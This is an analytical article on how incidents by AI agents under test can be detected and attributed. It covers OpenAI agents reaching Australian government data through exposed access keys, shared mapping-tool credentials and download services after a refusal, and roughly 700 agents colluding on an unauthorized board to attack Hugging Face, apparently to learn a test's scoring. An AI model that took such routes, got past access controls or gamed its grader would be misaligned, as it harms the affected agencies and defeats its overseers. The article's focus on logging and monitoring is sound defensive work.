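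According to Information Age, the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate agency. A refusal followed by another route to similar data is worth an alert, but the refusal and the successful access happened on different agencies' systems. OpenAI was better placed to connect them because both involved its own agent.

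OpenAI's first account of the damage was wrong about credentials. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology and a fuller account. The statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the items retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use for another 18 days. After such a notice, the affected service should check its own records and replace every credential the agent could have reached, without waiting for the operator to finish its review.

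### Three more agencies

OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian services. IT-Online describes how the agents reached the data. The last column of this table is an inference about what a typical access log would contain.

| Service | How the agents reached the data | Whom the log would probably identify |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Through a public mapping tool that supplies credentials for requests from visitors' browsers | The mapping tool or its credential |
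| Victorian Department of Health | With an exposed access key | The key's rightful holder |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Partly through other companies' browsing and download services | Those companies, for the requests they passed on |

In all three cases, a log could contain an identifier and still not identify the agent. If the mapping tool gives every visitor the same credential, the agent's requests are mixed with the public's. The agent's use of the exposed key is more likely to be detected. A key that normally serves one reporting system is probably used in a regular pattern, so requests from a new network address or for unfamiliar data could stand out. The log would still attribute those requests to the key's owner, and an analyst might begin by questioning the owner.

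Requests that pass through a download service are harder to trace. The institute would have to ask the service which customer was using it at a given minute, and the service could answer only if it kept its own log. There may also have been little to find, since the downloaded material appears to have been public and the agents' attempts to bypass access controls failed, although those attempts are the log entries most likely to justify an alert.

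Identifying the agent would not always establish that it had done something wrong. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the Victorian data should have been accessible, because that depends on the health agency's access policies. A log entry marked "allowed" records what the server permitted, which may be more than the agency intended.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Attribution took about a week from the end of the attack, far less than in the Medicare case.

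METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, describes about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Pooled records might have helped OpenAI here. If a gateway had logged every outgoing request from the 1,200 agents with one identifier shared across the test and another unique to each agent, OpenAI could have detected the attack as the number of agents taking the same unusual action rose from zero to several hundred. The gateway would also have to log the type of action. Counting every contact with Hugging Face would work less well, because developers routinely download models from the site and a test might do so legitimately.

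Hugging Face could have grouped the requests at its own end only if they shared an account, key or other identifier. Without one, 700 agents might look like unrelated visitors.

Access records would also have been weak evidence of motive. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers. An agent with either aim could read the same files, so investigators need the agents' messages or reasoning to tell the two aims apart.

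### What the operators' own reviews have found

OpenAI says the review that uncovered the Australian incidents covers "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". AI models do much of the reading. Information Age reports that the review involves about 50 petabytes of material, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

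Those numbers aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the number of alerts and the share that reviewers dismissed. One organization may also have been affected by many runs. The base-rate problem is severe at this scale. If 1,000 of a billion runs contain a real incident, a detector that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless runs will raise about 10,000 false alerts.

Access records could reduce the amount of data to search in such a review. If each run makes 50 calls and each record takes 300 bytes, the records of a billion runs fill 15 terabytes, or 0.03% of the 50,000 terabytes that OpenAI is searching. An operator could first look for runs that contacted unapproved addresses and read the full traces of only those. As the Australian cases show, this would miss an agent that works through an approved download service, because the agent contacts only an approved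 address. The operator would also have to log which page the agent asked the service to fetch.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on what share of breaches the review would have caught, which KBC doesn't report. Anthropic could estimate that share by adding transcripts of known breaches to the material and counting how many its reviewers find. It has such breaches to draw on, since it disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

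Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Not all of the improvement from 83 days comes from the alarm, because OpenAI has also stopped waiting until it fully understands an incident before notifying those affected. If it had followed that policy in August, Services Australia would have known about four weeks earlier without any better detection. One successful case also doesn't show how many incidents the alarm misses or how often harmless traffic sets it off.

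None of these incidents tests the case of a registered agent working for many users with valid tokens. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases were being tested, and the portal had no client identifier to log. The incidents are better evidence about who has the records needed to trace an agent than about how well a company could find duplicate expenses in its own log.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

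Organizations surveyed about incidents caused by agents can report only the ones they know about. On 1 August 2026, six weeks after the breach, Services Australia could honestly have answered that it knew of none. Organizations with poor logs may therefore report the fewest incidents, so a low figure could reflect either good security or poor detection.

A survey question about whether an organization can tell agents from people has a similar weakness. The company with the expense assistant might answer yes because every call by the assistant is logged under "expense-assistant". That answer is wrong if some employees also use browser agents, whose filings look like the employees' own in the log, but the manager who answers the survey has no way of knowing this. Another manager with identical logs might answer no because she has thought of browser agents, so the difference between the two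 answers would reflect what the managers had considered rather than what their logs contain.

Survey answers also depend on the exact wording of the questions. Respondents could read "Can you identify your agents?" as a question about a list of registered agents, the entries in one log or every action on every system. A company that sells identity software benefits from alarming results in a survey it pays for, and respondents drawn from its contacts may not be typical of other organizations.

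A company can test directly whether it can tell agents' actions from employees' in its logs. It could ask 20 employees to each file one expense by hand and another through an agent of their choice, then have an analyst label the 40 log entries without knowing which are which. An analyst who guessed would get about 20 right. If the analyst did no better than that, the company would know that its logs don't distinguish the two, even if it had reported otherwise in a survey.
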